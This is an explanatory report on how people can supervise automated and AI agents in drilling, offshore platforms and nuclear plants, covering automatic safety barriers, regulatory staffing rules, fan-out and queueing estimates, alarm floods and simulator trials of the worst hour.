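A well in Norway is a closer test, because software controlled the drilling itself. Halliburton (2025) announced that it and Sekal had delivered the well for Equinor with an automated "on-bottom" system, which works while the bit is cutting rock. The control loop was closed, so measurements from the well led to new commands for the rig without a person passing them on. The software steered the bit, managed the flow of mud and controlled equipment on the rig, within limits that its models calculated. Welmer adds that a remote operations team supported the work and stayed vigilant "at all times".

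The system drilled a real well on its own while people watched. Offshore (2025) attributes the "world's first" claim to the companies themselves. Neither Halliburton nor Welmer reports how often the crew intervened or whether they did so in time, which would best show how well supervision by exception worked.

At least one other automated drilling system has spread faster than the evidence for it. Havtil's *Order to Equinor technology development and use of digital well planning* (2025) concerns Novos, a drilling control system that Equinor was using on several rigs. Equinor told the regulator that it still rated Novos "ready for first use" and that the system's qualification, the process of showing that new technology meets the rules, had not advanced since 2022. Havtil called the spread to more rigs a serious breach and ordered Equinor to show that Novos could meet the requirements before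 putting it on any others, with a deadline of 1 June 2026. The order does not mention the Halliburton and Sekal system.

Aker BP plans to run the whole Yggdrasil area from Stavanger. PortNews' *Aker BP sends Hugin B topside to Yggdrasil* (2026) reports that the last large platform section left the yard in July 2026 and that production is due to start in 2027. Munin, one of the three platforms, has no living quarters, lifeboats or helideck. In Ulstein's *Yggdrasil defining the future of oil and gas* (2026), Kristian Bay Næss, who leads operations for Yggdrasil, says the control room can "start, run and safely shut down the entire process plant" without manual work offshore. Because the field is not yet producing, he is describing what the plant is designed to do.

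Conventional automation will carry out most actions. Siemens Energy, which supplies control systems for the platforms, describes the "one-button start-up" as a hierarchy of many automated sequences that help operators start the plant in the right order. The company expects the system to halve start-up time. Aker BP's *Demonstrated the Future of Oil and Gas Operations* limits AI agents at first to planning and to maintenance based on equipment condition. A Siemens Energy executive writing in POWER likewise describes AI that makes recommendations while operators keep the final authority.

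Parts of the plan have precedents. In 2019, Aker BP began running Ivar Aasen, a platform with a permanent crew, from Trondheim. Offshore Engineer's *Ivar Aasen Now Operated from Land* reports that the company had built identical control rooms on the platform and on land. AOG Digital's *Offshore Platforms Controlled from Land* says about 70 people worked offshore at the time, only four of them control room operators. This shows a company can move control ashore, but people were still on the platform to look at a faulty valve. Aker BP has also tested a robot on another platform, Edvard Grieg. Aker Solutions' *Successful robotics pilot boosts remote capabilities in Yggdrasil development* describes how operators in Stavanger scheduled inspection rounds, which the robot carried out by itself, taking pictures and measuring temperature and gas.

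Havtil audited the preparations for Yggdrasil in May 2026 and found four breaches of its rules, including in the qualification of automated sequences and in employees' participation in digitalisation projects (*Aker BP Yggdrasil industrial ICT safety instrumented functions*, 2026). Both matter to supervision by exception, because operators need grounds to trust the sequences they no longer carry out themselves.

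### Losing the picture

The main objection is that a person who seldom acts loses track of the operation. A driller who has raised the pump rate three times knows that the last increase brought up hardly any rock, but a supervisor who only saw three notices may not. When the agent escalates, the supervisor has to reconstruct the history of the well while the problem gets worse. The supervisor also gets less practice, because the agent handles the easy cases and passes on only the difficult ones. Havtil warns that a poor fit between technology, work processes and operators' awareness of the situation can increase the risk of accidents, and finds that companies do not always change their working methods as fast as they introduce automation.

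A more immediate problem is that supervision by exception works only if the exceptions stand out, and some control rooms already have too many alarms. Havtil (2026) ordered Equinor to reduce the rate of new alarms at Johan Sverdrup by August 2027, in both normal and critical situations, so that operators could notice and deal with them in time. Havtil's *Equinor Martin Linge process safety and technical safety* found too many standing alarms in the control room of another Equinor platform, where the company had extended a temporary exemption five times. Offshore reports that the regulator also found inadequate monitoring of the alarm systems at Valemon, which Equinor runs from land. Audits look for faults, so these three cases do not show how common the problem is, but they are evidence that a large, experienced company can struggle to keep alarms manageable even with conventional automation.

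Proponents can reply that approving every action doesn't keep people informed either, if they approve requests without reading them. They would give supervisors useful work instead. At Yggdrasil, Aker BP plans to always have a small team beside the control room technicians looking for ways to improve production. People who spend the shift deciding how the plant should run have more reason to follow what it is doing than people who wait for an alarm. Simulation can supply some of the missing practice. Siemens Energy describes a model of the field, fed with live data, on which operators can test decisions without affecting the plant.

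Both measures are sensible, but neither has a published record at Yggdrasil yet. Welmer's assurance that the remote team stays vigilant at all times is weaker, because it assumes what the critics dispute. Proponents have a better answer where the control room can bring a processing plant to a safe state and hold it there, because the supervisor then has time to work out what happened. A well being drilled allows less time, and the Equinor well had automatic safeguards to act before it reached a dangerous limit. So for the fastest problems, this version of supervision by exception relies on the safeguards rather than on the supervisor.

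## The case for safety that does not depend on the supervisor

If automatic safeguards have to handle the fastest problems anyway, a company could design all its protection against serious accidents to work without the supervisor's attention. Supporters of this approach still want supervisors to run the operation, but they don't want one missed message to cause a disaster. Their best-known argument was made more than forty years ago about conventional automation.

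### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, considered process plants in which automatic controllers act alone and an operator takes over when something goes wrong.

Bainbridge argued that designers may regard operators as unreliable and try to remove them from the system, but operators keep whatever tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. Nobody chose these tasks because people are good at them, and the designers may have given little thought to helping operators do them. She added that designers' errors can be a major source of trouble, though she admitted that people with data on this were reluctant to publish it.

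The operator's two main remaining jobs are to watch the automation and to take over from it. Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, but after a long period of watching may overshoot and swing around the target as an inexperienced operator does. They may also struggle to tell whether a swing comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy correction.

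Diagnosis suffers in a similar way. People best remember what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on former manual operators, and that later operators would never acquire the same skills.

Someone who takes over suddenly also knows little about the current state of the process, whereas operators of manual plants sometimes arrived fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for it.

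Bainbridge, citing vigilance experiments published in 1950, wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can replace continuous watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators log the readings doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. If a company installed a computer because it can decide faster and use more information than a person, the operator cannot check its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

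Operators take over when the process is going wrong, so they need more skill and a lighter workload than usual, but automation tends to provide the opposite. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may require the greatest investment in operator training.

In her five-page paper, she supports her reasoning with other people's studies. The half-hour limit applies to a person watching for rare signals, whereas many supervisors also take calls and plan work. She also accepted that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of practice. Her argument about fading skills is stronger because it doesn't depend on a particular number, only on the agent doing the routine work and the person doing the rest.

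Bainbridge expected people to stay heavily involved in the control room, and she chose remedies according to how much time a failure allows. If shutdown is simple and cheap, the plant should shut itself down. A person can shut it down if the process can safely wait several minutes. For somewhat faster failures, well-practised responses can provide more time. For failures that develop within a few seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant.

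### Leftover tasks in drilling

Teigen and Dørum (2024), two specialists at Havtil, apply similar reasoning to drilling in *Designing for human performance is key to ensure AI deployments are safe*. They use the term "leftover principle" for automating whatever is feasible and giving people the remainder. Designers of earlier machinery often considered this good practice because it replaced workers' heavy physical labour with a few scattered tasks.

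In drilling, the work left after automation is of two kinds. Some tasks are too minor or infrequent to be worth automating, such as adjusting settings by hand because two systems don't exchange data. Others are too complex, rare or irregular to automate, such as responding to unexpected conditions in the well. Doing the minor tasks does little to prepare a driller for the difficult ones.

For AI, this is still largely a warning about the future. Most companies told Havtil in 2023 that they did not feed AI output directly into safety-critical systems and used it mainly to support operators, so the AI was advisory. Teigen and Dørum also cite Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, who argues that AI makes Bainbridge's problem worse. People cannot easily inspect how AI reaches a result, and its performance can drift over time, which makes its behaviour harder to anticipate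 near the edge of its operating envelope.

*Artificial Intelligence and Major Accident Risk* (Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen, 2025), written by three safety specialists at Equinor, argues that the approaches proposed in AI risk guidance rely too heavily on humans as the "ultimate barrier" and assume that oversight is feasible. It cites two publications as examples, which shows that some people make this assumption but not how common it is.

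Oil companies use the word "barrier" for a measure that prevents an accident or limits the damage. A technical barrier is a piece of engineering, and an operational barrier is a safety-critical task that a person performs. A competent engineer would test that a shutdown valve closes before counting it as a barrier. If a company counts the supervisor as a barrier, it should be able to show that a supervisor on an ordinary night shift can notice the problem, understand it and respond in time.

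Ringstad and colleagues accept that AI could serve as a technical barrier, for instance by shutting down equipment. But they point out that developers have plenty of data from normal operation and very little from accidents, so a model may perform worst in an accident, when it is most needed. That is a good reason to keep the last line of protection conventional. Technical barriers should also, as far as practicable, be independent of other systems and able to withstand their failure.

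### Protection that acts at a fixed limit

Engineers call the separate safety system in a process plant a safety instrumented system. It is conventional automation that acts on its own, and it has three parts: a sensor, a logic unit and a final element. In a vessel that separates gas from oil, for example, the sensor measures the pressure, and the logic unit, often a small dedicated computer, compares the reading with a fixed limit. If the pressure is too high, the final element, in this case a valve, shuts off the flow into the vessel, and the supervisor finds out afterwards. A common design uses compressed air to hold the valve open against a spring, so the valve also closes if the air supply fails.

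The control system has its own sensor and valve, separate from those of the safety system. If the control sensor sticks at a low reading, the agent keeps letting gas in, but the safety sensor still measures the true pressure. If the two systems shared a sensor, a single fault could cause the dangerous pressure and hide it. For the same reason, an agent may read the safety system's measurements but should have no permission to change its limits.

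Safety sensors fail too, and can do so in either direction. Suppose each has a 1% chance of reading high when the pressure is normal, and a 1% chance of reading normal when the pressure is dangerously high. (Real sensors should do much better.) If the sensors fail independently, how they are arranged has a large effect.

| Arrangement | Chance of a false trip | Chance of missing a real danger |
|---|---|---|
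| One sensor | 1% | 1% |
| Two sensors, either of which can trip the system | About 2% | 0.01% |
| Three sensors, any two of which must agree | About 0.03% | About 0.03% |

The three-sensor arrangement reduces both kinds of error, but the calculation is too optimistic if one technician has calibrated all three wrongly.

Power grids use similar automatic protection. When demand exceeds generation, the generators slow down and the grid's frequency falls. If it falls too far, power stations disconnect to protect their machinery, which leaves even less generation, and the grid can collapse. Relays in substations therefore measure the frequency and cut off blocks of customers at preset values, which is known as load shedding. Each grid has its own settings, but in an invented example, relays on a 50-hertz grid might disconnect 5% of demand at 49 hertz, another 10% at 48.8 and another 10% at 48.6.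 If the first block is enough to stop the fall, the other customers keep their supply.

Nobody in the control room approves the disconnection, because the grid could fail while they read the request. People have already made the hard choice of whose supply to cut, and they have to restore it afterwards.

Wells are harder to protect this way because drilling has no universal safe state. An automatic response has to suit whatever the crew is doing at the time, and an approach called Safe Mode Management is meant to solve this problem. Emergency centres have fewer uses for fixed limits because, apart from automatic earthquake alerts, few of their decisions depend on a single measurement crossing a threshold.

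### How US nuclear rules connect staffing to design

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) now links operator licensing to whether a plant's safety depends on the operators. This link is part of Part 53, a set of rules for licensing commercial nuclear plants, published in final form in March 2026. Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors* explains that the framework is optional and took effect on 29 April.

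Part 53 sorts plants into two classes, which it defines in eCFR's *§ 53.725 General staffing, training, personnel qualifications, and human factors requirements* (the eCFR is the online edition of US federal regulations). A "self-reliant-mitigation facility" can deal with accidents without human action. Every other plant is an "interaction-dependent-mitigation facility". To qualify as self-reliant, a design has to pass the five tests in eCFR's *§ 53.800 Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities*:

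1. The plant meets its safety criteria without relying on people to limit the effects of an accident.
2. A systematic risk assessment confirms this for the events that the company must analyse.
3. No function required for safety depends on a human action.
4. The plant responds using only features that credible human errors cannot disable, and that need no manual operation if equipment fails.
5. The analysis identifies no important human action that the plant needs for defence in depth, meaning several layers of protection.

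The fourth test covers protection against the operator's own actions as well as protection that works without an operator. The same reasoning applies to an agent with an operator's permissions, since it could make an operator's mistakes and repeat them quickly.

At an interaction-dependent plant, operators and senior operators hold individual licences. The company proposes how many it needs and must support the number with an analysis of the work. According to NRC guidance, this approach replaces the staffing requirements in an older rule, from which companies with different staffing plans had to seek exemptions.

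A self-reliant plant has "generally licensed reactor operators" instead. Under eCFR's *§ 53.810 Generally licensed reactor operators*, anyone employed in such a post holds the licence automatically, provided they observe its conditions. The company still has to train and examine them. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 53.805 Facility licensee requirements related to generally licensed reactor operators* also requires the company to report their names every year and ensure that the plant still passes the five tests.

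The safety analysis gives these operators no credit for stopping an accident, but the plant must still have them. eCFR's *§ 53.730 Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel* requires enough of them to monitor every fuelled reactor continually. They must be able to start a shutdown immediately from wherever they work. Both classes of plant must also give the shift access to an engineer who can help with situations that the procedures and training do not cover.

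Under eCFR's *§ 53.740 Facility licensee requirements*, a reactor may change its output automatically in response to external signals if an operator, an automatic protection system or an automated control system can immediately refuse an unsafe demand. In an emergency, a company may depart from the conditions of its licence only if a qualified operator approves the action first. Operations centres could copy this division by letting machines make fast, predictable refusals and requiring a person to approve exceptions that nobody planned for.

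In April 2026 the NRC proposed another set of rules, Part 57, for very small reactors. Nuclear News' *NRC introduces microreactor regulatory framework* (2026) reports that NRC chairman Ho Nieh said the rules were intended for reactors of 100 megawatts or less, and described designs in which little complex safety equipment has to activate during an accident. According to the NRC's *Proposed Part 57*, applicants could include features and programmes that allow off-site or autonomous operation, and staffing requirements would reflect the smaller role of operators. POWER Magazine reports that one licensed operator might be able to oversee a whole fleet.

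This is still a proposal. The presidential order cited in NRC's *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026) requires the NRC to issue the final rule by 23 November 2026. Breakthrough Institute's *Part 57* cautions that the assumptions behind remote and autonomous operation will help determine whether the rule matches regulation to risk or creates new problems at its boundaries. Considering a data link failure is a useful check, because losing contact with a distant operator should not cause an accident if the reactor really needs no operator action.

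Drilling companies would find the five tests very hard to pass. Engineers can analyse a standard reactor design before anyone builds it, but each well goes through rock that nobody has fully measured.

### Designing for meaningful human control

Some researchers accept Bainbridge's diagnosis but want to make the supervisor's task achievable. *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight* (Johnsen and Park, 2025) defines meaningful human control as the ability of a system to be controlled by humans so as to avoid accidents, given what people can and cannot do. The system includes the organisation and its staff as well as the technology. Johnsen and Park consider this concept of control more useful than the human oversight required by the EU AI Act because it also covers staffing, training and how people work together.

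The method starts before anyone chooses the software. Designers define the problem for the whole system and decide which tasks belong to people. They then analyse each safety-critical task to find out what the person must notice and decide, what information they need, and how the work fits into the time available. Designers use the results to set the screens, alarms, procedures and responsibilities, which future users test. They should also check for boredom, since a person with too little to do may respond badly to a surprise.

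This analysis might show that a supervisor needs four minutes to work out why drilling mud is disappearing but has only two. The company could then improve the display, add a second person or automate the first response. If it does none of these, the supervisor will be responsible for a problem they don't have time to control.

Practice is also part of the remedy. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand briefly in each shift, or giving them simulator training where that was impractical. Teigen and Dørum propose that the system shift tasks between itself and the driller as conditions change, and report its uncertainty to the driller.

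The evidence for this approach is suggestive. Johnsen and Park drew on a literature review, interviews, workshops and case studies. In one example, designers used task analysis for a ship's bridge. Users were highly satisfied with the bridge, and it won safety and design awards, but neither result measures accidents. Johnsen and Park also point to aviation, which adopted human factors research early and has a very low accident rate. However, aviation has many other safety measures, so it is difficult to say how much human factors research contributed.

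The two remedies overlap. Johnsen and Park report that in a crisis it can take ten minutes to observe, understand and act correctly. A supervisor who needs that long cannot stop a failure that develops in seconds, however good the screen is. Their ranking of safety measures also puts removing the hazard first, well above procedures and training. The remaining disagreement is over whether a company may count the supervisor's response to slower and less familiar problems as protection.

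### False trips, unforeseen hazards and bypasses

Fixed limits can also trip when nothing is wrong, which stops production and may force operators to restart the plant by hand. Sensor voting makes these false trips rarer, and in a plant that can stop safely, an occasional one is acceptable in return for the protection. On a drilling rig, a false trip that stops the pumps could start the accident it was supposed to prevent. Bainbridge recognised that some processes, such as an aircraft in flight, have to be stabilised because they cannot simply be shut down. For those, engineers have to prove that the automatic response is safe even when it is triggered falsely.

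A limit on an effect can cover causes that nobody imagined, so critics are only partly right that limits protect only against hazards somebody foresaw. A pressure trip works the same way whether a stuck valve, a tired operator or an agent with a strange plan caused the pressure to rise. Bainbridge similarly thought that checks on human error should usually apply to the effects of actions, so that the checks require no assumptions about the operator's strategy.

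But the trip cannot respond to anything that nobody measures. Carroll's steering tool, for example, may reach the wrong target without crossing any limit. Assumptions can also go out of date. Load-shedding relays help because disconnecting a district removes demand, but if the district has many solar panels, disconnecting it on a sunny day also removes generation. An engineer has to notice that and change the settings.

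Automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. If the agent has to raise the pump rate every hour to bring up the same amount of rock, the trend should trigger an alarm long before any single rate is dangerous. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to monitor the process for unusual movements and to fail obviously.

Bypasses are a more ordinary weakness. Technicians have legitimate reasons to disable a protective function, such as testing a sensor. Suppose a function would fail once in 1,000 times when needed, and technicians bypass it for eight hours a month. That is about 1.1% of the month, so if dangers arise at random, the function will be unavailable about 12 times in 1,000. Part 53 addresses this by requiring plants to indicate automatically which safety systems are bypassed. A company can also make each bypass expire after a set time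 and prevent agents from creating one.

Finally, good protection can encourage careless operation. If an agent pushes the plant to its limit once a year, a protective function that fails once in 1,000 demands will fail to prevent an accident about once in 1,000 years. If the agent does so every week, the same function will fail to prevent one about once in 19 years. Somebody therefore has to count the trips and investigate each one as a fault in the agent or its envelope, even when the protection worked.

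## How many agents one person can supervise

The staffing ratios at DRAAS and ADNOC are for software that only advises. Fan-out is the number of agents one person can supervise effectively. Researchers have studied it mostly with simulated robots and drones, and more recently with simulated nuclear reactors.

### Neglect time and interaction time

Suppose that an agent performs acceptably for 30 minutes without attention and then needs 5 minutes of the supervisor's time. The 30 minutes are its neglect time and the 5 minutes its interaction time. While the agent runs unattended, the supervisor can spend 5 minutes on each of six others, then return to the first just as it needs help again. That makes seven agents:

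fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1 = 30 / 5 + 1 = 7

A company can raise the number of agents one person can supervise by building agents that run longer unattended or by shortening each intervention. Either doubling the neglect time to 60 minutes or halving the interaction time gives a fan-out of 13.

Both times are hard to measure. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood first estimated neglect time by giving a simulated robot a random goal and timing how long it ran before it arrived or got stuck. The estimates were much too high, because people didn't leave the robots alone that long. They saw trouble ahead and redirected a robot early, or gave it only a short task because they didn't trust it with a longer one. Timing how long each robot kept working after a command gave more realistic results.

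An operations centre would make the same mistake if it took the neglect time from a vendor's test of the agent without a supervisor. If a supervisor checks the agent every 10 minutes, its neglect time is 10 minutes, even if it could run longer unattended, and the fan-out falls from 7 to 3.

Interaction time includes the time a supervisor takes to work out which agent needs attention, recall what it was doing, understand the problem, and then tell it what to do. The formula treats interaction time as fixed, although Olsen and Wood expected it to grow with the number of agents, because the supervisor would have more agents to review and more situations to recall.

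*An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Nehme and Cummings, 2007) identifies other assumptions behind the formula. The formula assumes that the supervisor responds to every request immediately, is never idle while an agent needs help, and never attends to the wrong agent. No supervisor works like this, so seven agents is a best case.

### Adding the time agents spend waiting

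Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added waiting time to the formula (a UAV is a drone). If each agent in the example waits 5 minutes before the supervisor attends to it, the result is:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1 = 30 / (5 + 5) + 1 = 4

Cummings and Mitchell's calculation counts each minute an agent waits as a minute of the supervisor's attention. That is reasonable if the supervisor has failed to notice the request and is doing nothing useful, but too severe if the supervisor is helping another agent. They present the result as an upper limit, not as a forecast of what a particular person can do.

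In the experiment, twelve people, most of them with military or flying experience, each supervised four simulated military drones that flew planned routes by themselves. The participants changed routes and schedules when something unexpected happened. Each completed two half-hour sessions, a quieter one with seven such events and a busier one with thirteen.

Three participants used each of four types of software support. One group worked from a table of times, and another saw the same information as a timeline. A third had the timeline plus advice on how to avoid busy periods. The fourth group supervised by exception, at level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, with software that automatically armed and fired the drones' weapons unless the participant vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

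Most of the waiting time, 63% in the quieter session and 72% in the busier one, occurred because participants hadn't noticed that a drone needed attention. Much less of it came from queues, in which a drone waited while the participant dealt with another.

When Cummings and Mitchell put the busier session's waiting times into the formula, the calculated fan-out fell by between 36% and 67%, depending on the software support. The group with the veto had the smallest fall, 36%, so automating the routine actions reduced the loss of capacity.

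The group that received advice had particular trouble in the busier session, when its members kept adjusting the schedule to remove predicted busy periods while overlooking drones that needed help. Advisory systems also take up attention, so adding one does not necessarily let a person supervise more agents.

The percentages are very uncertain because each group had only three people. They also describe a change in a calculated limit, not observed results with larger fleets, since nobody supervised more than four drones. The finding about unnoticed requests is more useful. Cummings and Mitchell recorded this kind of waiting when a drone needed help and the participant was otherwise idle but had not noticed. A manager who measured only how busy the supervisors were would have counted that time as spare capacity.

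### A queue of escalations

Waiting time also depends on the number of agents, which is what the formula is meant to find. Queueing theory deals with this problem directly. Nehme and Cummings model the supervisor as a single server, like a shop with one cashier.

Suppose that each agent acts alone inside its operating envelope and escalates 0.6 times an hour, or once every 100 minutes. Each case takes the supervisor 6 minutes on average, so the supervisor can handle ten an hour. Ten agents send six an hour and keep the supervisor busy 60% of the time. The mean wait before the supervisor starts on a case is:

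mean wait = share of time busy / (cases the supervisor can handle per hour − cases arriving per hour) = 0.6 / (10 − 6) = 0.15 hours, or 9 minutes

| Agents | Supervisor busy | Mean wait | Chance of waiting more than 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30% | 2.6 minutes | 9% |
| 10 | 60% | 9 minutes | 31% |
| 12 | 72% | 15.4 minutes | 45% |
| 14 | 84% | 31.5 minutes | 64% |
| 16 | 96% | 144 minutes | 90% |

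Going from ten agents to fourteen adds 40% to the work but makes the mean wait three and a half times as long. Escalations come in clusters, and a busy supervisor has little free time to clear a backlog before the next cluster arrives. With seventeen agents, cases arrive faster than the supervisor can handle them, and the queue keeps growing. The simple fan-out formula gives 94 / 6 + 1, or 16.7, for these agents. That is a poor target for a staffing plan because it is the point at which the arrangement breaks down.

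The calculation assumes that escalations arrive at random and independently of each other, that one supervisor takes them in order, and that handling times follow an exponential distribution, in which most cases are short and a few are very long. If every case took exactly 6 minutes, the mean waits would be half as long. But if phone calls and reports stretch the average case from 6 minutes to 7.5, the mean wait with ten agents rises from 9 minutes to 22.5.

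If a tenth of the escalations from fourteen agents are urgent and the supervisor handles those first, their mean wait falls from 31.5 minutes to 5.5, while the mean wait for the others rises to about 34. This works only if the agents, or the rules that sort their messages, can identify urgent cases.

Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people who were busy more than 70% of the time performed much worse. A 70% limit would allow the supervisor in the example to handle at most eleven agents. The mean wait would then be almost 12 minutes, which may be fine for a slow loss of pump efficiency but is far too long for a well that is losing mud. A centre therefore needs to know how long each type of problem can wait as well as how busy its supervisors are.

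The number of agents can also be misleading when they do different jobs, and minutes of work are a more informative measure. Suppose a supervisor has eight learned pump controllers, which each escalate once every two hours, and two language-model agents that arrange maintenance, which each escalate three times an hour. Each escalation takes the supervisor 4 minutes if it comes from a controller and 8 minutes if it comes from a language-model agent. The controllers then take up 16 minutes of every hour and the language-model agents take up 48, so these ten agents create 64 minutes of work an hour. The supervisor also loses time when switching between such different problems.

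### Storms, shared faults and alarm floods

The most doubtful assumption is that escalations are independent. A storm can affect every rig in a region, and a network fault can cut off the readings of every agent in the centre. Agents that run on the same language model may all misread the same unusual report and send the supervisor ten matching requests, which look like independent opinions but come from one mistake.

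If all ten agents in the example escalate at once, the supervisor reaches the last one after 54 minutes, and the mean wait is 27 minutes. If this happens once a month, it adds ten cases to more than 4,000, so it hardly affects the monthly average wait. A second supervisor would cut the longest wait to 24 minutes, which may still be too long.

An explosion at a conventionally automated refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994 shows how a shared disturbance can affect a control room. According to Direction risques chimiques' *Explosion et incendies Raffinerie Texaco*, a Belgian government summary, a thunderstorm disturbed the whole refinery, and during the morning staff shut down every unit except one. In that unit, some valves closed after a low-level alarm. One failed to reopen, but the control room display showed it as open, and several vessels overfilled.

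The European Union's Joint Research Centre found that the process upset triggered so many alarms that they overwhelmed the operators, and that the screen layout made the cause hard to understand. The operators eventually tried to send the excess fluid to a flare to burn safely, according to Process Engineering's *Luck helped mitigate Texaco fire*. The flare system was overloaded, a corroded pipe gave way, and about 20 tonnes of liquid and vapour escaped. The resulting explosion injured 26 people, and rebuilding the refinery cost about £48 million.

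Alarms were only one of the causes. The case summary *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, also lists poor maintenance, a modification whose consequences nobody had assessed, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. More staff might have helped find the stuck valve, but they would have been looking at the same confusing screens.

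One lesson in the Institution of Chemical Engineers' *Milford Haven incident summary 24 Jul 94* is to limit the total number of alarms to what the operator can effectively monitor. ISA-18.2, an American standard for alarm management, and EEMUA 191, a British guide, both treat about one alarm every ten minutes per operator as an acceptable long-term average. ISA-18.2 puts the manageable maximum at about two every ten minutes, and engineers commonly regard more than ten in that time as a flood.

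The ten agents in the queue example send one escalation every ten minutes, which uses up this whole allowance and leaves none for the plant's ordinary alarms. An escalation usually takes longer to deal with than an alarm because it requires a decision and an answer, so alarm limits are generous for escalations.

Averages can also hide alarm floods. If an operator gets 100 alarms in ten minutes and none for the rest of the day, the daily average is 0.7 per ten minutes, which looks excellent. Centres need to report the number of alarms in the worst ten minutes separately.

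Software can group related escalations so that the supervisor gets fewer messages. If a network fault cuts off readings to ten agents, the supervisor should get one message that reports the loss and lists the sites, with how long each can safely wait. The message must make any exception stand out. If nine rigs are idle and the tenth is pulling pipe out of a well, the supervisor needs to see the tenth first.

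### Operators running several reactors

Nuclear engineers have studied this question in experiments with qualified staff in realistic control rooms. Most conventional nuclear plants run one or two reactors from each control room, and Canadian plants run up to four. Some designers of small modular reactors, which can be built largely in factories, want to run as many as twelve from one. The experiments used simulated plants with conventional automation, in which operators still carried out many actions themselves.

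*Human Performance in Operation of Small Modular Reactors* (Blackett, Eitrheim and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 pilot study in Halden, Norway. Two operators with experience of conventional plants took turns running three simulated reactors alone. They started up reactors, changed their output and adjusted the boron in the cooling water, while the researchers introduced faults such as a burst tube in a steam generator. The operators also had to sort sounds into categories, which showed how much attention they had to spare.

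Both operators could run the three reactors even in the hardest scenarios, although their workload rose when they had tasks on more than one. Neither confused one reactor with another, a risk the researchers had expected. The pilot shows that one person can sometimes run three reactors, but with only two participants and a simplified simulator, it cannot show how often an operator would fail. Blackett and colleagues do not consider a lone operator a realistic way to staff such a plant.

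*Staffing in Small Modular Reactors* (Arigi and Eitrheim, 2024) describes a larger study that used a better simulator. Twenty licensed operators from the United States and Sweden worked in four crews of two and four crews of three, and each crew ran six reactors. Operators in crews of two usually took three reactors each. Those in crews of three took two each, but these crews also spent more time watching the whole plant, and sometimes one member did only that.

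When researchers made a reactor's power rise abnormally, every crew of three noticed within seconds on the large overview screen, while the crews of two missed it for at least a few minutes. The smaller crews relied more on alarms, and as the scenarios got harder they no longer checked all of each other's actions.

The two groups nevertheless rated their own workload similarly. Arigi and Eitrheim suggest that the pairs may have kept theirs manageable by dropping checks and general monitoring. Supervisors may believe they can cope because they have stopped doing tasks that nobody misses on an ordinary day, so a centre should be careful about relying on their own assessment.

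Crew size may not be the only reason for the large difference in detection. The pairs took part first, and the first two crews learned about the plant in a classroom without practising on the simulator. All the crews were new to running several reactors. The scenarios lasted at most 20 minutes, so the study also provides little evidence about the end of a long, quiet shift.

A staffing ratio that works in one control room may fail in another, and larger crews do not always perform better. Arigi and Eitrheim summarise an experiment from 2000 in which crews of four outperformed crews of three in a conventional plant. In a simulated advanced plant with passive safety features, however, crews of two outperformed crews of four, despite a higher workload. The experimenters attributed this to control room designs that suited different crew sizes. In a 2010 experiment, crews of three performed their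 tasks better with one nuclear process than with two, but were more aware of the overall situation with two.

A second supervisor may be most valuable for the spare attention they provide. In *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, Whetten, Goodrich and Guo tested 48 people who searched for mines with simulated robots, either alone or in pairs. In the harder version, with fourteen robots, pairs found only 9% more mines than individuals did, but each member of a pair answered 42% more questions from a simulated commander and reported much less mental effort. Whetten and colleagues suggest that the remaining mines were scattered and harder to find, which kept the pairs from using their spare attention. In an operations centre, a second supervisor might use that attention to notice rising pressure, a benefit that a company would overlook if it measured only task output.

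Experience at real plants cannot yet show how many agents one person can supervise. The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority's *A human reliability analysis (HRA) taxonomy for small modular reactors (SMR)* (2026) reports that there is little public experience of operating such reactors. In *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation* (2026), NRC specialists Morrow and Hughes Green expect automation to produce periods of low engagement followed by sudden spikes in mental demand. They say operators already experience this pattern and that it will probably be more pronounced in advanced reactors.

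### Testing the worst hour

A centre can begin by analysing the work. NEI, the American nuclear industry's association, proposed using task analyses of operators' workload to decide how many people small modular reactors need. Such an analysis also provides the handling times for a queue calculation.

Process plants also have a method for judging whether a planned staffing level is safe. The consultancy Entec developed it for HSE in 2001. The assessors choose scenarios that could lead to a major accident. For each one, they answer yes-or-no questions to establish whether the people on shift could detect the problem, diagnose it and bring the plant to a safe state in time. They check, for example, whether phone calls would distract the operator and whether help could arrive soon enough. They then rate factors such as training, fatigue and procedures against descriptions of practice ranging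 from bad to good.

The method suits operations centres because it starts from a dangerous event rather than an average workload. Assessors would need to add questions about the agents, such as how many would escalate at once, what each would do while it waited, and whether the supervisor could tell which to help first.

These assessments still rely on people's estimates of how long a task will take. To determine the ratio for a particular centre, the company has to test its own staff on the worst hour they could reasonably face. It can take the busiest hour from a year of records and add a fault that affects many agents at once, such as a lost data link. Ordinary shift staff should then work through that hour on a simulator while handling their usual phone calls and reports. Some trials should take place at night and begin after several quiet hours, since a fresh supervisor who expects an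 emergency will do better than one on a real shift.

For each escalation, the company should record when the supervisor noticed it, when they started work on it, and when they made a safe decision. It can then compare these times with how long the well or plant could have waited. The trial should also include a few problems that no agent reports, because a supervisor who is busy with escalations may not be watching anything else.

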